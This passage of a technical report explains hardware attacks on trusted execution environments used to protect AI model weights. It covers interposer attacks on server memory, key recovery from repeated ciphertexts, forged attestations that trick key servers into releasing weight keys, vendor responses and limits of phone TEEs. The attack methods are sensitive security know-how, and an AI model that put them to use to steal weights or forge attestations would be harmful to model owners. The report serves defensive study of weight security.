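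An accelerator that always writes its zeros would close this second leak. Constant-time memory access doesn't hide the architecture, though, because a larger layer uses more addresses. To hide it, the chip would have to add misleading accesses, which take extra time, or keep all its data inside the package.

### Why identical data gives identical ciphertext

In 2025, three attacks on server processors used an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker plugs between the memory modules and their slots. The attacks exploited a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times.

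Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because it changed the encryption with every write. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel dropped the per-write change in its server processors so that they could protect up to 1 TB.

An attacker can use repeated ciphertexts to recover a key without decrypting anything. To sign an attestation, the processor splits a secret number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. A four-bit piece picks from 16 entries. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the processor fills the table, and later recognises which entry the processor picks. If it picks entry 11, the piece is 1011, which is 11 in binary.

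The same weakness can expose weights directly. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights from TEEs by analysing ciphertexts.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | A signing key from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Secrets from protected memory |
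| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Attestation keys from Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a program protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments (TEEs) built into server processors. An essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes with under $1,000 of equipment. The attackers could then forge attestations that passed Intel's verification software.

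Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through the second address. The interposer starts doing this only after the server has booted, which, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), lets it evade a startup check for duplicate addresses.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) was the first of these attacks on DDR5, the newer type of memory. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The interposer could observe only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted there. The attacker therefore needs control of the software as well as physical access, but the owner of a server has both.

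Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key while the processor signed a single attestation. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it as fully trustworthy. On AMD's processors, they recovered signing keys even from a constant-time program, because constant-time code doesn't change how the processor encrypts its memory.

An attacker who has stolen an attestation key can obtain a model's weights without breaking their encryption. He runs the loading program on an unprotected machine and uses the stolen key to sign a false statement that the program is running inside a TEE. The key server checks the signature and the program's hash, finds both valid, and sends him the key that decrypts the weights.

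The GPU's attestation didn't prevent this kind of deception. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running a chat program for a language model without any TEE. They did this without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU or breaking its encryption, because the forged processor attestation let them pair their machine with someone else's GPU. They didn't report stealing a model's weights, although a key server that relies on these checks would be exposed.

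### The vendors' answers

*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD planned no countermeasures because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel also considers such attacks out of scope. It told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

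This exclusion conflicts with one of the uses that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose, which is to install a model on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer. They do list physical attacks among the remaining risks, and they cite the research organisation RAND, which recommends confidential computing against the most capable thieves but requires a TEE that protects against physical attacks. By AMD's own account, SEV-SNP doesn't meet that requirement.

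Since TEE.fail, some operators have begun to check where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a protected machine runs in a data centre, where guards and access controls make it hard to install an interposer. A key server can also accept only specific processors that the owner knows are in a secure place.

At the time of the Ritual engineer's essay, an ordinary attestation from Google's cloud didn't prove that the machine was in one of Google's buildings, because the engineer could start the same published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same. Intel has published a method called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let a data centre's operator sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. The engineer considers this the most important near-term development but notes that the software for it had not yet appeared. In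 September 2026, *TEE Anchor* proposed a similar organisational endorsement that works across TEEs from different makers.

These checks are useful for a model in a cloud data centre, but they can't help the ultrasound manufacturer, whose machines are in customers' clinics.

Guards can't stop every attack on attestation either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an earlier generation of server processors, that uses only software and so needs no interposer. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

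### Phones and small devices

Many phones have a TEE based on Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor and its memory into a normal and a secure part. The secure part is usually small. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) found that programs in OP-TEE, an open-source TEE, could use only about 7 MB. MobileNet V2, a network designed for phones, needed 630 MB to run.

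One proposal is to load the network into the trusted execution environment (TEE) in pieces. The TEE decrypts one layer, runs it, deletes its weights and loads the next. If a layer is too large for the TEE's memory, the TEE can process a few neurons at a time. For example, a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons has four million weights, which take up 16 MB at four bytes each. Processing 200 neurons at a time reduces this to 1.6 MB, but the device has to load and decrypt ten pieces for this layer in every run.

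It would be faster to run the first layers in normal memory and protect only the later ones, which tend to contain more information about the training data. VanNostrand and colleagues suggested this for large networks but didn't test how much the unprotected layers would help a thief. A thief could copy those layers exactly, and Qaiss and colleagues found that someone who already has the first layers needs far fewer labelled photographs to train the rest.

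Disguising weights kept outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) may not protect them, as the ArrowMatch attack showed for fine-tuned models. VanNostrand and colleagues did not design their system to resist hardware or side-channel attacks, so even a network that runs entirely inside a phone's TEE may leak its weights to someone with a probe.
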